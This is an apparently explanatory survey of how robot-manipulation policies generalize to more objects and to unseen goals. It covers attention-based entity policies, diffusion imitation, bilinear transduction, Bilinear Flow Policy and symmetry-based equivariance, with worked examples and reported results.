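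(u, e₁, e₂, e₃, g₁, g₂, g₃)

A fourth block makes the input list longer than the network's first layer can accept. Zhou, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Architectures for Compositional Generalization in Control*, describe the usual workaround, which is to make the list long enough for the largest test and fill the unused slots with zeros during training.

The network can then receive a fourth block, but it has learned nothing about slot 4. Training changes each first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. The slot 4 inputs are always zero during training, so their weights keep their random starting values. When a real block appears there, those random weights feed its position into the rest of the network, which can also spoil the pushes of the other three blocks.

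Even the slots used in training have separate weights, so a network that can push the block in slot 1 has to learn the same push again for slot 2. Li, Jabri and colleagues (2019) ran into this problem in *Towards Practical Multi-Object Manipulation using Relational Reinforcement Learning*, when they taught a simulated arm to stack blocks, adding one block at a time. An ordinary network never learned to stack six. The researchers suggest that each extra block changes the input so much that stacking becomes a new learning problem for the network.

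### Shared weights for a set of blocks

The numbering of the blocks is arbitrary, so it shouldn't affect how the arm moves. Let σ be any reordering of a list x. A function f is **permutation invariant** if f(σx) = f(x), so reordering the input leaves the output unchanged. It is **permutation equivariant** if f(σx) = σf(x), so reordering the input reorders the output in the same way. The arm's movement should be invariant. A list of the directions the blocks have to go should be equivariant, because each direction belongs to a particular block.

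Zhou and colleagues prove that if the reward and the physics don't depend on how the blocks are numbered, neither does the optimal policy, provided each block keeps its own target when the order changes. The proof also needs the best action to be unique. If two blocks are equally good to push first, a policy could choose between them by slot number and still be optimal. The blocks don't have to be identical, since their colour or shape can be part of e₁, e₂ and so on.

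A design called Deep Sets has this invariance built in:

π(s, g) = ρ( Σᵢ φ(u, eᵢ, gᵢ) )

The network φ turns each block, together with its target and the state of the arm, into a vector. A second network, ρ, turns the sum of these vectors into an action. Because φ is the same for every block, whatever it learns from one block applies to all of them, and the sum has the same number of entries for three blocks as for thirty. But the sum for six blocks may be about twice as large as any sum that ρ received in training with three, so the agent can take more blocks as input but may not handle them well. Averaging the vectors instead of summing them avoids this particular problem.

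Deep Sets leaves all interactions between blocks to ρ, which receives only the sum. Graph networks handle interactions earlier. In Li and colleagues' version, every block is a node that exchanges messages with every other node in three rounds, so the number of messages grows with the square of the number of blocks. Learned weights determine how much each message counts. Self-attention, the central operation in the transformers behind language models, does nearly the same thing.

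Zhou and colleagues trained both Deep Sets and self-attention policies on simulated tasks with cubes and switches. With reinforcement learning, an ordinary network failed to learn to rearrange three cubes. A self-attention policy learned the task and, without further training, could also rearrange larger sets, in tests with up to six cubes. Zhou and colleagues report that their policies succeeded on new tasks more than 15 times as often as ordinary networks. Where that ratio holds, the ordinary networks must have succeeded less than 7% of the time.

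### One attention layer, step by step

Deep Sets requires the target for each block to be specified in advance. A robot that receives its goal as a photograph has to match blocks to targets itself. *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels* (Haramati, Daniel and Tamar, 2024) uses attention to do this. An image encoder first splits each picture into 24 "particles", short lists of numbers that describe the position, size and appearance of a small patch. Some particles from the current picture describe cubes, and some from the goal picture describe where the cubes should go.

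Call the current objects x₁, x₂, … and the goal objects y₁, y₂, …. One attention layer then works as follows:

1. It computes a query q(xᵢ) for each current object, and a key k(yⱼ) and a value v(yⱼ) for each goal object. (This "value" is just a vector and has nothing to do with expected reward.)
2. It scores every pair by the dot product q(xᵢ) · k(yⱼ) / √d, where d is the length of the vectors.
3. For each current object, it turns the scores into positive weights αᵢⱼ that add up to 1. Each weight is proportional to the exponential of its score.
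4. It outputs zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ v(yⱼ) for each current object.

Suppose there are red, green and blue cubes, each with a target of the same colour, and the queries and keys represent colour. Matching colours score 4 and different colours score 0. Since e⁴ ≈ 54.6, the red cube gives the red target a weight of 54.6/56.6 ≈ 0.965 and each other target a weight of about 0.018. If v(yⱼ) is the position of target j, the output for the red cube is close to the position of the red target. Reordering the cubes reorders the outputs in the same way, while reordering the targets leaves the outputs unchanged.

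The complete network shares information between the encodings of the current objects, matches these objects to the goal objects, and then shares information between the current objects' encodings again. This way, the encoding of one cube can reflect another cube in its way. A final attention layer combines the encodings into a single vector, and an ordinary network uses that vector to compute the arm's movement.

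The same layer becomes less precise as the number of objects grows. With twelve cubes and the same scores, the red target's weight falls to 54.6/65.6 ≈ 0.83, and the other eleven targets share the rest. If their average position is 30 cm from the red target, the output misses the red target by 1.1 cm with three cubes, 2.5 cm with six and 5.0 cm with twelve. A matching score of 8 would keep the miss at about 0.1 cm even with twelve, but a 1.1 cm miss may be good enough during training with three cubes, in which case training would not raise the score further. These numbers are invented, but whenever the scores are finite, each added target lowers the weight on the right one. This kind of failure would be in the goal encoding, because the arm could make the right push if it had the right target.

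### From three cubes to six

Haramati and colleagues trained an agent to push three cubes, with colours drawn from six options, to the positions shown in a goal image. They then tested it with one to six cubes. An episode succeeds only if every cube ends up close to its target. They also report the share of individual cubes that reach their targets.

The success rate per object and the success rate per task diverge quickly as the number of objects grows. If an agent places each object with probability 0.95, and the outcomes are independent, it completes a three-object task with probability 0.95³ ≈ 0.86 and a twelve-object task with probability 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54. An agent could therefore fail nearly half of the twelve-object tasks without being any worse at placing each object than it is in three-object tasks.

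The last column of the table shows how often the agent would place all the cubes if each had the success rate in the third column, independently of the others. All figures are percentages.

| Cubes | All cubes placed | Cubes placed, individually | All placed, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 96.3 | 98.1 | 96.2 |
| 3 (training) | 83.8 | 94.2 | 83.6 |
| 4 | 72.3 | 91.2 | 69.2 |
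| 5 | 57.0 | 87.6 | 51.6 |
| 6 | 39.8 | 82.6 | 31.8 |

If the agent had still placed each cube 94.2% of the time, it would have placed all six about 70% of the time. The fall from 83.8% to 70% therefore comes from having more cubes to place, and the further fall to 39.8% comes from placing each cube less reliably. With four or more cubes, the agent completes the whole task somewhat more often than it would if failures on different cubes were independent. Its failures probably cluster, as they would if one clumsy push displaced two cubes.

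Haramati and colleagues trained the policy on at most three cubes, but they trained the image encoder separately on pictures of the six-cube scene. These results therefore test how well the policy handles more cubes and provide little evidence about perception.

Agents that trained with fewer cubes generalized much worse to one extra cube. Haramati and colleagues measured the final distance, in simulator units, between the worst-placed cube and its target. Adding a fourth cube after training with three raised this distance from 0.034 to 0.051. Adding a third after training with two raised it from 0.024 to 0.091, and adding a second after training with one raised it from 0.017 to 0.256.

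The attention formula may partly explain the last result. With a single target, the only weight over targets is 1 whatever the score, so the layer never learns to match colours during training. This holds only roughly, because the real network also receives particles that show other things. Haramati and colleagues give the broader explanation that an agent trained with one cube never has to take other cubes into account. It may not have learned to steer around them or to tell their targets apart.

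Haramati and colleagues also ran tests that kept the number of cubes at three but changed their weight or colour. An agent trained on red, green and blue cubes succeeded 91.9% of the time with those colours, and 88.1% when the cubes were ten times as heavy. With colours that were new to the policy but not to the encoder, it succeeded only 37.9% of the time. Colour doesn't affect how a cube slides, so the agent still had the skill it needed. Haramati and colleagues suspect that the encoder sometimes represented a cube and its target as different colours, or two cubes as the same colour. The agent succeeded more often, 55.0% of the time, with colours that were also new to the encoder, which the researchers take as a sign that the combination of colours matters more than the novelty of each one.

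A different image encoder caused a worse mix-up. It often put two cubes into one code, and the agent learned to push both cubes to the midpoint between their targets. The agent almost never completed the task.

### Twelve cubes and three targets

Haramati and colleagues also describe an agent that trained with three cubes and then handled twelve. The goal image showed a red, a green and a blue cube, while the table held four cubes of each colour. The agent gathered the cubes around the target of the same colour.

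This is a smaller change than going from three targets to twelve, because the goal image contained three cubes, as in training, and only the current state was unfamiliar. The task also allows more error, because the agent only has to bring the four cubes near one position, which they can't all occupy. The evidence consists of example runs without a success rate, but it shows that the policy can keep applying the same push in a crowded scene.

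### A bound on the error from extra objects

Haramati and colleagues say that a class of value functions generalizes over the number of objects if, after training on up to M objects, the error on M + k objects grows at most linearly in k. The simplest such class takes a plain average of one-object values:

Q(s₁, …, s_N, a) = (1/N) Σᵢ v(sᵢ, a)

If v has an error below ε for one object, the average has an error below ε for any number of objects. This form can't represent interactions between objects, though, because the value of one object never depends on another.

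Their main theorem covers a form closer to attention. It assumes that the optimal value function is

Q*(s₁, …, s_N, a) = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ v*(sⱼ, a)

where the weights wᵢⱼ are positive, depend on the objects and the action, and add up to 1 for each i. The learned function Q̂ must have the same form. For every number of objects from 1 to M, its values must be within ε of the optimal ones and its weights within δ. Then, for M + k objects with k at most M − 1,

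|Q̂ − Q*| ≤ 3ε + δ · (3(M + k) + 2)/(1 − γ)

With M = 3, the theorem covers four and five objects, but not six or twelve. The agents used γ = 0.98, so each extra object adds 150δ to the bound. If the attention weights are accurate to within 0.01, the bound for five objects is 8.5 + 3ε, on a scale where values run from 0 to 50. An error that large could easily change which action looks best. The theorem also requires accuracy with one and two objects. Training on exactly three doesn't ensure this, although the agent did well with one and two.

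The assumption about Q* fails for some simple tasks. For a single object, the formula reduces to v*(s, a), so v* is the value of an object that is alone on the table. A weighted average can't be lower than the lowest of these values. If two blocks each need ten steps of work and the reward of 1 comes when both are in place, each block alone has a value of about 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82, or slightly less if the first action serves the other block. Together they take about 20 steps, so the true value is about 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67, which is lower than any weighted average of the two separate values.

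The reward in Haramati and colleagues' experiments causes the same difficulty, because it is based on the cubes' average distance from their targets and one cube stays in place while the arm moves another. For their tasks, the theorem is therefore better read as a motivation for using attention than as a guarantee. They note that the agent's average return fell roughly linearly with the number of cubes, as the theorem would suggest. But longer delays before each cube is moved could alone produce a similar curve.

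Permutation invariance alone doesn't make a network generalize to more objects than it saw in training. Haramati and colleagues construct a value function that ignores the order of the objects but uses at most two of them. It can be exactly right with one or two objects and wrong with three, so no test with two objects would reveal the error.

### Learning from demonstrations

The same attention network does much worse when it learns by imitation. In *EC-Diffuser*, Qi, Haramati and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the many ways a demonstrator can do the task. A demonstrator can move n cubes in n! orders, which is 6 for three cubes and 720 for six. If some demonstrations start with the red cube and others with the blue one, a network that outputs a single action may move toward a point between them.

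EC-Diffuser uses a diffusion model, which refines random noise step by step into a plausible sample. It can therefore produce one of several recorded behaviours without averaging them. The model generates future particles together with the actions, so it predicts where the cubes will go. The agent carries out the first action and then generates a new plan.

Qi and colleagues trained on demonstrations with three cubes. The table gives the percentage of individual cubes that reached their targets. The second method is also a diffusion model with object codes but doesn't generate future states, and the third is Haramati and colleagues' network trained by imitation.

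| Method | 1 cube | 2 | 3 (training) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC-Diffuser | 99.3 | 98.1 | 88.6 | 85.8 | 76.7 | 71.1 |
| Diffusion over actions only | 90.3 | 50.1 | 38.5 | 20.7 | 15.8 | 12.2 |
| Attention with plain imitation | 11.1 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.3 |

The third method already fails with three cubes, so an architecture that accepts any number of objects isn't enough if the learning method can't learn effectively from the data.

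EC-Diffuser's 71.1% success rate with six cubes is per cube. If each cube's outcome were independent of the others, it would place all six 0.711⁶ ≈ 13% of the time. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since failures clustered in Haramati and colleagues' experiment.

In a harder task, PushT, the arm has to rotate T-shaped blocks to the right orientation. A block left at a random angle is off by 90° on average. After training with three blocks, EC-Diffuser was off by 47° with three and by 53° to 54° with four. The fourth block added little error, but the agent was already far from reliable with three. In separate runs with a fixed number of blocks, its average error was 15° with one, 26° with two and 46° with three, so most of the error arises within the training range.

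The action-only diffusion model was no better than chance with four T-shaped blocks. It was also at chance with three, so its result with four doesn't show how well it generalizes to more objects.

### Objects that get in each other's way

Cubes with well-separated targets mostly require the arm to repeat one skill. If the objects interact, the agent also has to avoid some of them, choose the right order and plan further ahead. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a chess piece whose destination is occupied, so the other piece has to move first. They built a hand-coded controller that handled one object at a time with a policy trained for that step, but it could knock one cube off the table while pushing another into place.

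Haramati and colleagues tested how much ignoring interactions between objects hurts performance by comparing their agent with SMORL, an earlier method that picks one target at a time. Both agents received exact positions instead of images and trained with three cubes at random targets. On that task, SMORL succeeded 93.2% of the time and their agent 97.8%. When all the targets were next to each other, SMORL's success rate fell to 71.6%, while their agent's was 96.3%. Both tests used three cubes, so SMORL's 22-point drop comes from the cubes being in each other's way.

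More objects also make the task longer, which probably helps explain the low scores with eight cubes in Park and colleagues' experiments. Bortkiewicz and colleagues trained agents to move two boxes, and the agents then did well at moving three. But all three boxes had been present during training, so the third box was not a new input.

Blocks interact more in stacking, because each one rests on those below. Li and colleagues trained a graph network to place one block, then two, and then to build towers of two to six, moving on when it mastered each height. It stacked six blocks 75% of the time after 30 million steps, while an earlier method that used human demonstrations reached 32% after 2.3 billion steps. The graph network failed when it was trained on six blocks from the start, or when the number varied at random between one and six, so the architecture was not enough without the gradual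 schedule.

An agent that had learned to stack N blocks could usually stack N + 1 without further training, but its success dropped sharply beyond that. It did better when it had to divide the extra blocks among two or three towers. Both tests add the same number of blocks, so the height of the tower must explain much of the difference. Li and colleagues suggest that taller towers are harder to keep stable and that the arm would need to refine its technique. If they are right, the agent lacks a skill it needs for taller towers. The failures they describe include the arm knocking blocks off the table and the tower falling with too little time left to rebuild it.

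Their network also needed enough rounds of messages to handle the whole tower. Cutting the rounds from three to one lowered success from 93% to 90% on four blocks, but from 75% to 40% on six.

Training with more blocks didn't always help with new arrangements. An agent that had learned to build towers of four did better at pyramids of five and six blocks than one that had learned towers of six. In a pyramid, a block may rest on two others, and Li and colleagues suspect that the second agent had become too specialised in placing blocks straight on top of each other.

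Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021) tried a much broader range of goals in *Asymmetric Self-Play for Automatic Goal Discovery in Robotic Manipulation*. They trained two policies, Alice and Bob. Alice rearranged the objects on a table, and Bob then had to reach the same final arrangement from the original one. Alice earned a reward when Bob failed, which favored harder goals, and Alice's own actions showed that each goal was possible. Training scenes contained up to ten objects of many shapes.

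Bob later did many tasks that the researchers had designed separately, including setting a table. Placing blocks in the right order became crucial when Bob had more than three to stack. Bob learned the order to some extent but didn't generalize to towers of arbitrary height. A tower of four or five blocks contains fewer objects than Bob could encounter in training, so the number of objects can't explain the difficulty. Bob practised only arrangements that Alice had produced, and tall towers were probably rare among them.

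## Learning how actions should change when the goal changes

A network with shared weights can push a fourth block because it applies the same rule to every block. Handling a target on the left half of the table requires a similar rule for positions, one that computes the arm's movement for a new target from its movement for a familiar one. Bilinear transduction (Netanyahu et al., 2023) learns such a rule by comparing training examples with one another.

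### An anchor plus a residual

Let x be an input, such as a state and a goal, and let h(x) be the correct output. An ordinary network predicts h(x) directly from x. Bilinear transduction first picks a training example x′, called the anchor, and computes the residual Δ = x − x′. It then predicts

h(x) ≈ f(Δ) · g(x′) = f₁(Δ)g₁(x′) + … + f_p(Δ)g_p(x′)

One network, f, turns the residual into a list of p numbers, and another, g, does the same for the anchor. The prediction is the dot product of the two lists. A robot's action consists of several numbers, each predicted from its own pair of lists. In training, the method draws two examples at random, treats one as the anchor for the other, and adjusts both networks to reduce the error.

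If a model learns the function h(x) = x from training inputs between 20 and 40, an input of 50 is out-of-support. But 50 can also be written as an anchor of 35 plus a residual of 15. The anchor is a training input, and the residual is the difference between two others, 22 and 37. Written this way, the query is out-of-combination instead, because training never paired this anchor with this residual, as their sum is outside the range.

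Here the correct rule is Δ + x′, which lists of two numbers can express exactly. If f(Δ) = (Δ, 1) and g(x′) = (1, x′), their dot product is Δ · 1 + 1 · x′ = Δ + x′. For Δ = 15 and x′ = 35, this gives 50. Lists of one number are not enough, because no product f(Δ)g(x′) equals Δ + x′ for every pair.

The new combination would still be a problem for an ordinary network that received Δ and x′ together, because nothing in training fixes its output there. The dot product does fix it, as this table of correct outputs shows:

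| Residual | Anchor 20 | Anchor 25 | Anchor 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 25 | 35 |
| 5 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| 15 | 35 | 40 | ? |

The eight known entries all lie in the training range. Lists of two numbers can only produce tables of rank 2 or less, so the third column must be a weighted sum of the first two. The top two rows give the weights, −2 and 3. Any model of this form that fits the eight known entries must therefore predict −2 × 35 + 3 × 40 = 50 for the missing one.

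The same reasoning applies to the half table. Suppose a block must move from 10 cm right of the midline to 10 cm left of it. A suitable anchor is a recorded push from 40 cm to 20 cm right of the midline. The residual is a 30 cm shift to the left for both the block and its target, and many pairs of recorded pushes differ by such a shift.

### What the guarantee requires

Netanyahu and colleagues prove a bound on the error outside the training range under three assumptions, including coverage and low rank. Coverage means that training includes pairs like the eight known entries in the table, so that only the bottom right corner is missing. Low rank means that the correct output is a dot product of short lists of numbers.

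The third assumption, conditioning, requires the top left block to vary enough to determine the weights reliably. If the first two anchors were 20 and 21 instead of 20 and 25, the weights would be −14 and 15. Errors of 0.1 in the two entries beside the gap could then shift the prediction by up to 2.9, compared with 0.5 for the original anchors.

If all three assumptions hold and the training error is small enough, the average squared errors satisfy

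test error ≤ κ² (1 + 64 M⁴/σ⁴) · training error

Here κ is larger when some of the necessary pairs are rare in training, M is the largest correct output, and σ is larger when the conditioning is better. The definitions imply that κ is at least 3 and M is at least σ, so the factor is at least 9 × 65 = 585. Even in the best case, then, the bound allows a typical error about 24 times as large as in training. The guarantee is loose, but it tightens as the training error falls. Yang and colleagues' bound for new goals contains a term for the distribution shift that training can't reduce.

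Low rank is probably the hardest assumption to justify for a robot. On an open table, shifting the block and its target together shifts the arm's whole path, so the correct action changes in a regular way. In a maze, moving the goal a short distance to the other side of a wall can reverse the correct first move. This depends on where the wall is, which short lists are unlikely to capture.

Tests on simple curves give some idea of which functions suit the method. After training on inputs between 20 and 40, the method accurately continued periodic curves beyond that range. It also continued a curve that repeated while growing in height, which a model with built-in equivariance failed to do. It did much worse on a polynomial of degree eight.

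Netanyahu and colleagues attribute the success on periodic curves to the curves' symmetries, which produce low rank. A wave such as sin(10x) has rank 2. But a polynomial of degree eight can also be written exactly as a dot product of two lists of nine numbers, so rank alone doesn't seem to explain the failure on the polynomial. Poor conditioning may be part of the reason.

### Why the reach ends one data width out

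Two training inputs between 20 and 40 can differ by at most 20. Queries with a familiar anchor and a familiar residual therefore range from 20 − 20 = 0 to 40 + 20 = 60. A query of 61 would need a residual of at least 21, which is larger than any in the training data. The method can extend the range by one data width in each direction, and its predictions in Netanyahu and colleagues' test were accurate to about that distance.

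The method also limits the anchors for each query to those whose residual is close to some difference between two training examples. For a query of 50, these are the anchors from 30 to 40. An anchor of 25 is excluded because it would need a residual of 25, which is not close to any of those differences.

The guarantee weakens before the limit. At 60, the only possible anchor is 40 and the only possible residual is 20. The rest of the table must then be anchor 20 and residual 0, because any other choice would fall outside the training range or leave nothing to compare. One known entry, in the top left corner, is not enough to determine a rule with two terms.

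The right half of the table is 60 cm wide, so the whole left half lies within one data width, and its far edge is exactly at the limit. If the table extended another metre to the left, the arm would need new recordings from closer to the added section.

### Reaching, pushing and a robot hand

Netanyahu and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that learned by imitation. In two tasks, an arm had to move its gripper to a point or push an object to a target. For each, they recorded 1,000 expert demonstrations with goals on one side and tested goals in a region of equal size on the other. In a third task, a robot hand with 30 action dimensions was trained on 100 demonstrations of grasping a ball and carrying it to a target. No test goal was farther outside the training range in any direction than the width of the training data.

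At the start of an attempt, the method chooses a recorded trajectory as the anchor by comparing goals. At each step t, it subtracts the trajectory's state at step t from the robot's current state, predicts an action from the trajectory's state and the difference, and carries out that action.

The table gives the average distance between the final position and the new goal, in simulator units, over several network sizes. The fourth method receives the anchor and the residual but processes them with an ordinary network instead of a dot product.

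| Method | Reaching | Pushing | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.035 |
| Linear model | 0.007 | 0.258 | 0.337 |
| Standard network | 0.036 | 0.258 | 0.331 |
| Anchor and residual, ordinary network | 0.036 | 0.159 | 0.409 |
| Bilinear transduction | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.147 |

In reaching, a linear model did just as well as bilinear transduction, presumably because the right movement is close to a linear function of the gripper's position and the target. In pushing, bilinear transduction came about 13 times closer to the goal than the standard network.

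The linear model never learned to push, even to familiar targets, so its poor score on that task has little to do with extrapolation. In separate runs with a fixed network size, it missed familiar targets by 0.220 and new ones by 0.260.

In those same runs, the fourth method missed familiar targets by only 0.022 but new ones by 0.337, while bilinear transduction missed familiar targets by 0.016 and new ones by 0.022. Evidently, comparing a case with an anchor isn't enough for pushing, and the dot product also has to restrict how the anchor and the residual combine.

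With the robot hand, bilinear transduction did better than the alternatives but still missed by about four times as much as the expert. The advantage disappeared when the researchers added a first layer of sine functions to every model. Bilinear transduction then missed by 0.365, compared with 0.341 for the fourth method.

### The same product without an anchor

A dot product can also help an agent that learns values. Hong, Yang and Agrawal (2022), in *Bilinear Value Networks*, split the value of an action into

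Q(s, a, g) = f(s, a) · φ(s, g)

The first part represents what the action does in the current state, and the second represents the direction from that state to the goal. In Schaul and colleagues' earlier design, the second part depended only on the goal. Hong and colleagues argue that this is too restrictive in complex environments, because the direction to a goal usually changes as the agent moves.

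Suppose an agent has tried one action in a state while pursuing one goal, and a different action in the same state while pursuing a second goal. A network that processes the state, action and goal together has never received the first action with the second goal. In the split version, each part has already received its own inputs, so the case is out-of-combination, meaning that only the combination is new. But if the second goal lies outside the training range, φ still receives an unfamiliar input, and the method has no anchor to turn it into a familiar one.

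Hong and colleagues trained a simulated arm on one half of the goal space, or on goals near the centre, then continued training on the remaining goals. They turned off hindsight relabeling in the first stage because the relabeled goals could have included goals reserved for the second. The split network learned the new goals faster than a single network.

If f represented only local dynamics, the agent should have been able to keep it fixed and retrain φ alone. The version that did this also learned faster than the single network, but it levelled off well below the version that retrained both parts. The separation between dynamics and goals was therefore incomplete. Because every agent practised on the new goals, the experiment shows faster adaptation but gives little evidence of how the agents would have done without that practice.

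### Camera images and more than one right action

Bilinear transduction predicts a single action, so it may average demonstrations that reach the same goal in different ways. It also assumes compact coordinates and a good rule for choosing anchors. *Bilinear Flow Policy*, a paper from October 2026, tries to remove the single-action limitation and relax both assumptions.

Its method, BFP, uses flow matching, which generates an action by starting from random numbers and moving them step by step with a learned velocity. Different starting numbers can lead to different valid actions. BFP computes each component of this velocity as a dot product of features of the residual and features of the anchor:

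v_k = f_k(δ; A, τ) · g_k(z′; A, τ)

Here A is the partly formed action, τ is how far it has progressed from noise to a finished action, z′ is the anchor's encoding, and δ is the difference between the encodings of the current case and the anchor. Each encoding combines the robot's position, the goal's coordinates and camera image features. These features come from an image network trained earlier on other data, and its weights stay fixed.

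BFP partly learns its rule for choosing anchors. In training, it collects candidate anchors from other demonstrations at a similar phase of the task, such as grasping or lifting, and a second network scores them. The policy trains mostly on high-scoring anchors, and the scoring network learns to favour anchors from which the policy predicts held-out examples well. For a new goal, BFP first finds a demonstration whose goal differs from the new one by an amount similar to those seen in training, then uses the scores to choose a moment in that demonstration as the anchor.

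The error bound extends to the whole distribution of generated actions, with extra factors for how sharply the learned velocity can change and how well training covers the partly formed actions. Its assumptions are also harder to check. According to *Bilinear Flow Policy*, the learned anchors and compact encodings are meant to make coverage and conditioning plausible but don't guarantee either.

On one-dimensional problems with two equally likely answers, BFP reduced the average error outside the training range from 0.506 for a standard flow policy to 0.321. Perfect sampling would have given an error of 0.086, so BFP's error was still large.

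### Results on new goals

The robot tests covered five simulated tasks, including pen rotation, pushing and stacking, in seven versions. The scores below are success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs per version, with 100 familiar and 100 new goals in each run. The first two columns are for policies that received camera images, and the last is for policies that received exact positions.

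| Method | Familiar goals, images | New goals, images | New goals, exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard flow policy | 91 | 30 | 43 |
| Difference-aware retrieval | 93 | 28 | 36 |
| Latent analogies | 71 | 6 | 34 |
| Built-in symmetry | 96 | 42 | 78 |
| Bilinear transduction | 96 | 58 | 86 |
| BFP | 97 | 79 | 96 |

The standard policy handled familiar goals nearly as well as the others, and most of the differences appear only on new goals. With exact positions, the older bilinear method reached 86%. BFP beat it by 10 points with exact positions and by 21 points with images, which fits BFP's aim of making the comparison work for cameras.

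Two of the methods in the table also learn from differences between examples. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues, 2026) proposed retrieving the nearest training examples, predicting from each one and its residual, and combining the predictions. As *Bilinear Flow Policy* points out, the predictor isn't bilinear, so nothing restricts its output for a new combination of example and residual. If training compares each example only with its nearest neighbours, the training residuals are small, and a distant goal produces a residual larger than any of them.

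*Compositional Transduction with Latent Analogies* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaced the subtraction with a learned analogy based on how many steps separate states. One policy predicts the analogy, and a second turns it into actions. With images, this method succeeded at picking up a cube only 11% of the time even on familiar goals, so its 6% on new goals isn't a clean test of extrapolation. The BFP researchers adapted both methods to their own tasks, and the original designs may do better elsewhere.

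BFP did worse on new goals when the starting position also varied. When a robot hand had to carry a ball to a new goal, BFP succeeded 99% of the time if the ball always started in the same place, but 54% of the time if its starting position varied. With varied starting positions, it still succeeded 99% of the time on familiar goals.

In two real-robot tasks, placing a mug on a plate and inserting a pipette into a test tube, BFP succeeded with 50% of new goals, bilinear transduction with 39% and the standard flow policy with 18%. Most of BFP's lead over bilinear transduction came from the pipette task, where it scored 50% against 34%. On the mug task it scored 51% against 45%, a difference that could be due to chance because each score had a standard error of 5 points. The researchers trained each method only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

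Bilinear transduction often failed on these robots by freezing. It advances through the anchor trajectory according to elapsed time, so when the robot falls behind, the residual includes the delay and becomes increasingly unlike those seen in training. In simulation, BFP succeeded on 81% of new goals when it chose anchors by learned score within the current phase, compared with 67% when it chose them by elapsed time and 66% with random anchors.

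### Image features and larger networks

With the fixed image network, BFP succeeded with 76% of new goals. When the researchers trained an image network from scratch together with the policy, success fell to 45%. Subtraction works only if a difference between features means the same thing in training and testing, and the researchers suggest that the fixed network provides such features.

But the version trained from scratch also did badly on familiar goals, with a 59% success rate against 99% for the version with fixed features. Both versions kept roughly three quarters of their success rate on new goals. The fixed features clearly make BFP a better policy overall, but this comparison doesn't show that they improve extrapolation in particular.

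The standard flow policy reached 30% of new goals with the fixed features and 37% with an image network trained from scratch, so good image features alone don't explain BFP's results.

Another possible explanation is that the dot product simply makes BFP less flexible and so prevents overfitting. If so, a more powerful network should remove BFP's advantage. Replacing each policy's network with a transformer, which processes sequences of actions better, widened the gap instead. On new goals, success rose from 59% to 69% for BFP, whose structure restricts how it can extrapolate, and fell from 30% to 20% for the standard policy. All versions stayed between 94% and 99% on familiar goals.

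### Two checks before deployment

The assumptions behind the bound suggest two ways to estimate how well BFP will handle new goals without running the robot on them. The first is to compare trained versions of a policy by their prediction error on held-out familiar examples. If the bilinear structure fits the task, a version with lower error on those examples should also have lower error on new goals.

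The researchers checked this on 180 saved versions of BFP, ranking each against others trained for the same task. The 20% with the highest error on familiar goals ranked about 48 percentile points worse on new goals than the 20% with the lowest. For the standard flow policy, versions with lower error on familiar goals didn't consistently have lower error on new ones.

The second check measures how well 20,000 residuals from training cover the residual BFP would use for a given goal. Predictions tended to be worse for the fifth of cases with the poorest coverage than for the fifth with the best. A user could therefore look for a better anchor or collect more demonstrations before letting the robot try a poorly covered goal.

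The errors in both checks measure how closely the policy's predictions matched an expert's actions in states the expert visited. They leave out the mistakes that build up once the robot acts on its own predictions. A low error makes success more likely but doesn't give a success rate.

### Goals that can be subtracted

All these comparisons require the difference between two goals to be meaningful. BFP receives the target as explicit coordinates or an orientation, even when it observes the scene through cameras. In the mug task, separate software found the plate in a depth image and calculated its position. The BFP paper leaves goals given as images or words to future work.

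Changes in a goal are hard to compare when the goals are raw pixels. Subtracting one photograph of a block from another leaves a mark at both places where the block stood, so the same 10 cm shift produces a different residual for every starting point. A residual from the left half of the table would match none from the right half. With coordinates, the same shift always gives the same number. There is no obvious way to subtract one written instruction from another.

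Netanyahu and colleagues also found that some examples shouldn't be compared. They trained a model to predict where a robot should grasp bottles, mugs and teapots in new positions and sizes. Comparing all objects with one another gave an average error of 0.068. When a second network learned from 600 labelled pairs which comparisons to make, the error fell to 0.024, about the same as when they supplied the correct object types.

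A fourth block causes a more basic problem, because the residual is undefined if every recording contains at most three blocks. No anchor then has a position or target to subtract from the fourth block's. Bilinear transduction could handle one block at a time with shared weights, but it would then need another way to account for blocks that obstruct each other.

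## Symmetry as a source of generalization to new goals

Bilinear transduction has to learn from examples how the right action changes with the goal, but sometimes this follows from geometry. If a robot on an open floor can walk to a point five metres to the east, the same walk turned 90° left ends five metres to the north.

### Transforming state, action and goal together

Let T be a reversible transformation, such as a rotation by 90°, that acts on states, actions and goals. T is a symmetry of a goal-conditioned problem if transforming all three together changes neither the dynamics nor the reward:

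P(Ts′ | Ts, Ta) = P(s′ | s, a)

r(Ts, Ta, Tg) = r(s, a, g)

Tangri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, apply this definition to robot arms. The sparse reward meets the second condition because rotating a block and its target together leaves the distance between them unchanged. T can act differently on different parts of an action. When a scene turns about a vertical axis, the horizontal part of a gripper's movement turns with it, but its vertical movement and the opening of its fingers stay the same. If a walking robot's actions are joint torques, they don't change.

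The optimal value of a transformed case is the same as that of the original. Tangri and colleagues prove this by treating the state and the goal as one larger state and applying an earlier result for problems without goals. It also follows directly from value iteration, which starts with Q₀ = 0 everywhere and repeats

Qₖ₊₁(s, a, g) = r(s, a, g) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Qₖ(s′, a′, g)

1. Q₀ is zero everywhere, so Q₀(Ts, Ta, Tg) = Q₀(s, a, g).
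2. Suppose the same equality holds for Qₖ. Because T is reversible, we can write every possible next state as Ts′ and every next action as Ta′. The update for the transformed case is then r(Ts, Ta, Tg) + γ Σₛ′ P(Ts′ | Ts, Ta) maxₐ′ Qₖ(Ts′, Ta′, Tg).
3. The reward and the transition probabilities equal their untransformed versions by the definition of a symmetry, and Qₖ does by assumption. The whole expression therefore equals Qₖ₊₁(s, a, g).
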